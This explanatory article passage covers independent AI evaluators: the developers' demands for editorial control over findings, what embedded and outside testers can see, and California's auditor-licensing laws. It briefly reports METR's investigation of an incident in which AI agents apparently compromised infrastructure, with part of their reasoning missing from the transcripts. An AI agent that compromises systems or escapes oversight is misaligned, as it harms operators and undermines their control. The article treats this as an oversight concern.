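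Anthropic and OpenAI both promised that evaluators would be free to report what they found. According to Reuters, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Anthropic had proposed a similar rule for legislation in June. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes that proposal, which would require evaluators to protect confidential information but otherwise let them publish almost anything, including concerns about the developer's conduct during the review.

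Anthropic's first choice was Accenture's Faculty. Anthropic and Accenture had announced a partnership in December 2025 and they run a joint business group, the kind of tie the evaluators' open letter opposed. Reuters describes what seems to be the same letter, which had more than 200 signatures by October, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's. The letter also calls for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. He is right, but the signatories use the same argument against having a business partner do the work.

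In October Reuters reported that both developers had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as of 5 October, the companies were still asking for strict editorial control. They said the companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. One of the two people also said the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have changed.

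Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

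Reuters relied on unnamed sources, so readers can't check the sources' account of the talks. But Anthropic's reply confirms that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. OpenAI's position leaves open who decides what is confidential. Another person who knew about past dealings told Reuters that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk. An evaluator may therefore be allowed to publish a conclusion but have to leave out the strongest evidence for it.

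Later terms vary in how much they let evaluators publish. METR accepted narrow redactions at Anthropic, while Transluce can't publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models. A new evaluator with little reputation has less bargaining power than METR or Transluce, and neither of California's laws gives it a right to publish.

### What embedded and unaffiliated evaluators can see and say

| | Embedded evaluator | Unaffiliated author |
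|---|---|---|
| Models | Unreleased and released, as the company allows | Public products and downloadable models |
| Evidence about causes | Transcripts, training and interviews with staff | Mostly public documents and the product's behaviour |
| Comparisons between companies | Difficult if the contract bars work for a rival | Possible on the same day with the same prompts |
| Choice of subject | Agreed with the company | Free, within the law and the terms of use |
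| Publication | Subject to redactions and sometimes approval | No approval needed |

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much inside access can add. METR planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up spending six, over three visits. Its investigators got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Nobody outside the company could have studied the agents' reasoning or noticed that some of it was missing.

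A finding from inside a company may not apply to the product it sells. Tom's Guide reports OpenAI's claim that its agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup. Customers need to know how that setup behaves, and an independent evaluator can test it without relying on OpenAI's figure.

Invited evaluators may also answer only a narrow question. METR's summary of its work on Claude Opus 5.5 covered the model's ability to speed up AI research but not whether it followed its intended goals and limits. METR did the work unpaid and approved the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary. An outsider might choose a question that neither METR nor Anthropic thought important.

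### Would licensing raise quality or shut people out?

Supporters of licensing compare it to financial auditing. According to Citizen Portal, the head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported AB 1405, argued that registered auditors could give people the kind of confidence in AI that audited accounts give them in businesses. A customer who can't judge a test method would at least know which auditor was responsible for it, what conflicts of interest the auditor had to avoid and where to complain. AB 1405 also requires auditors to keep their evidence for ten years. These rules would make it harder to sell worthless safety certificates after only brief testing.

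The public seems to support the idea. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey by the nonprofit Fathom in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs. But Fathom sponsored SB 813, and the survey measured opinions of IVOs, not whether they work. In another survey they cite, respondents rated a mix of IVOs and other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature because the field lacks objective standards. It warned that a registry without them would encourage audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust". The Chamber represents companies that might have to pay for audits, but the objection is sound. The final law requires auditors to follow widely recognized standards where appropriate ones are available, and many AI risks have no such standards. For now, registration is likely to improve records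 and disclosure more than the tests.

Fees could favour large firms. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5–10 million a year to run. If fees covered the full cost and 200 auditors shared it equally, each would pay $25,000 to $50,000 a year. With 1,000 auditors, each would pay $5,000 to $10,000, still at least about as much as Dose Check's whole budget. The final scheme may cost less, and the agency could charge small auditors less.

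AB 1405 also treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting its independence rules. It treats them as meeting its audit report rules too, as long as they address the required subjects. This avoids duplicate regulation, but a safety researcher without an accounting licence must meet every rule separately, even if the researcher knows far more about AI.

The California and Illinois rules don't make an uninvited test less valid. But by 2029 a company could respond to an embarrassing report by pointing out that the report's author isn't a registered auditor. This would be irrelevant because the registry covers a different kind of work, but a journalist might not know that. Authors can prepare for this objection by adding a sentence under the title: "This is a test of a public product and not a covered AI audit under California law."

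Outsiders will still have some official ways to take part. SB 813 directs the agency to consider standards and best practices published by independent experts, so a small project's method could influence the criteria even if its author never becomes an IVO. Under AB 1405, anyone will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor. If an auditor claimed to have tested a chatbot's safeguards and an outsider reported evidence that the tests never took place, the state could investigate and remove the auditor from the registry.
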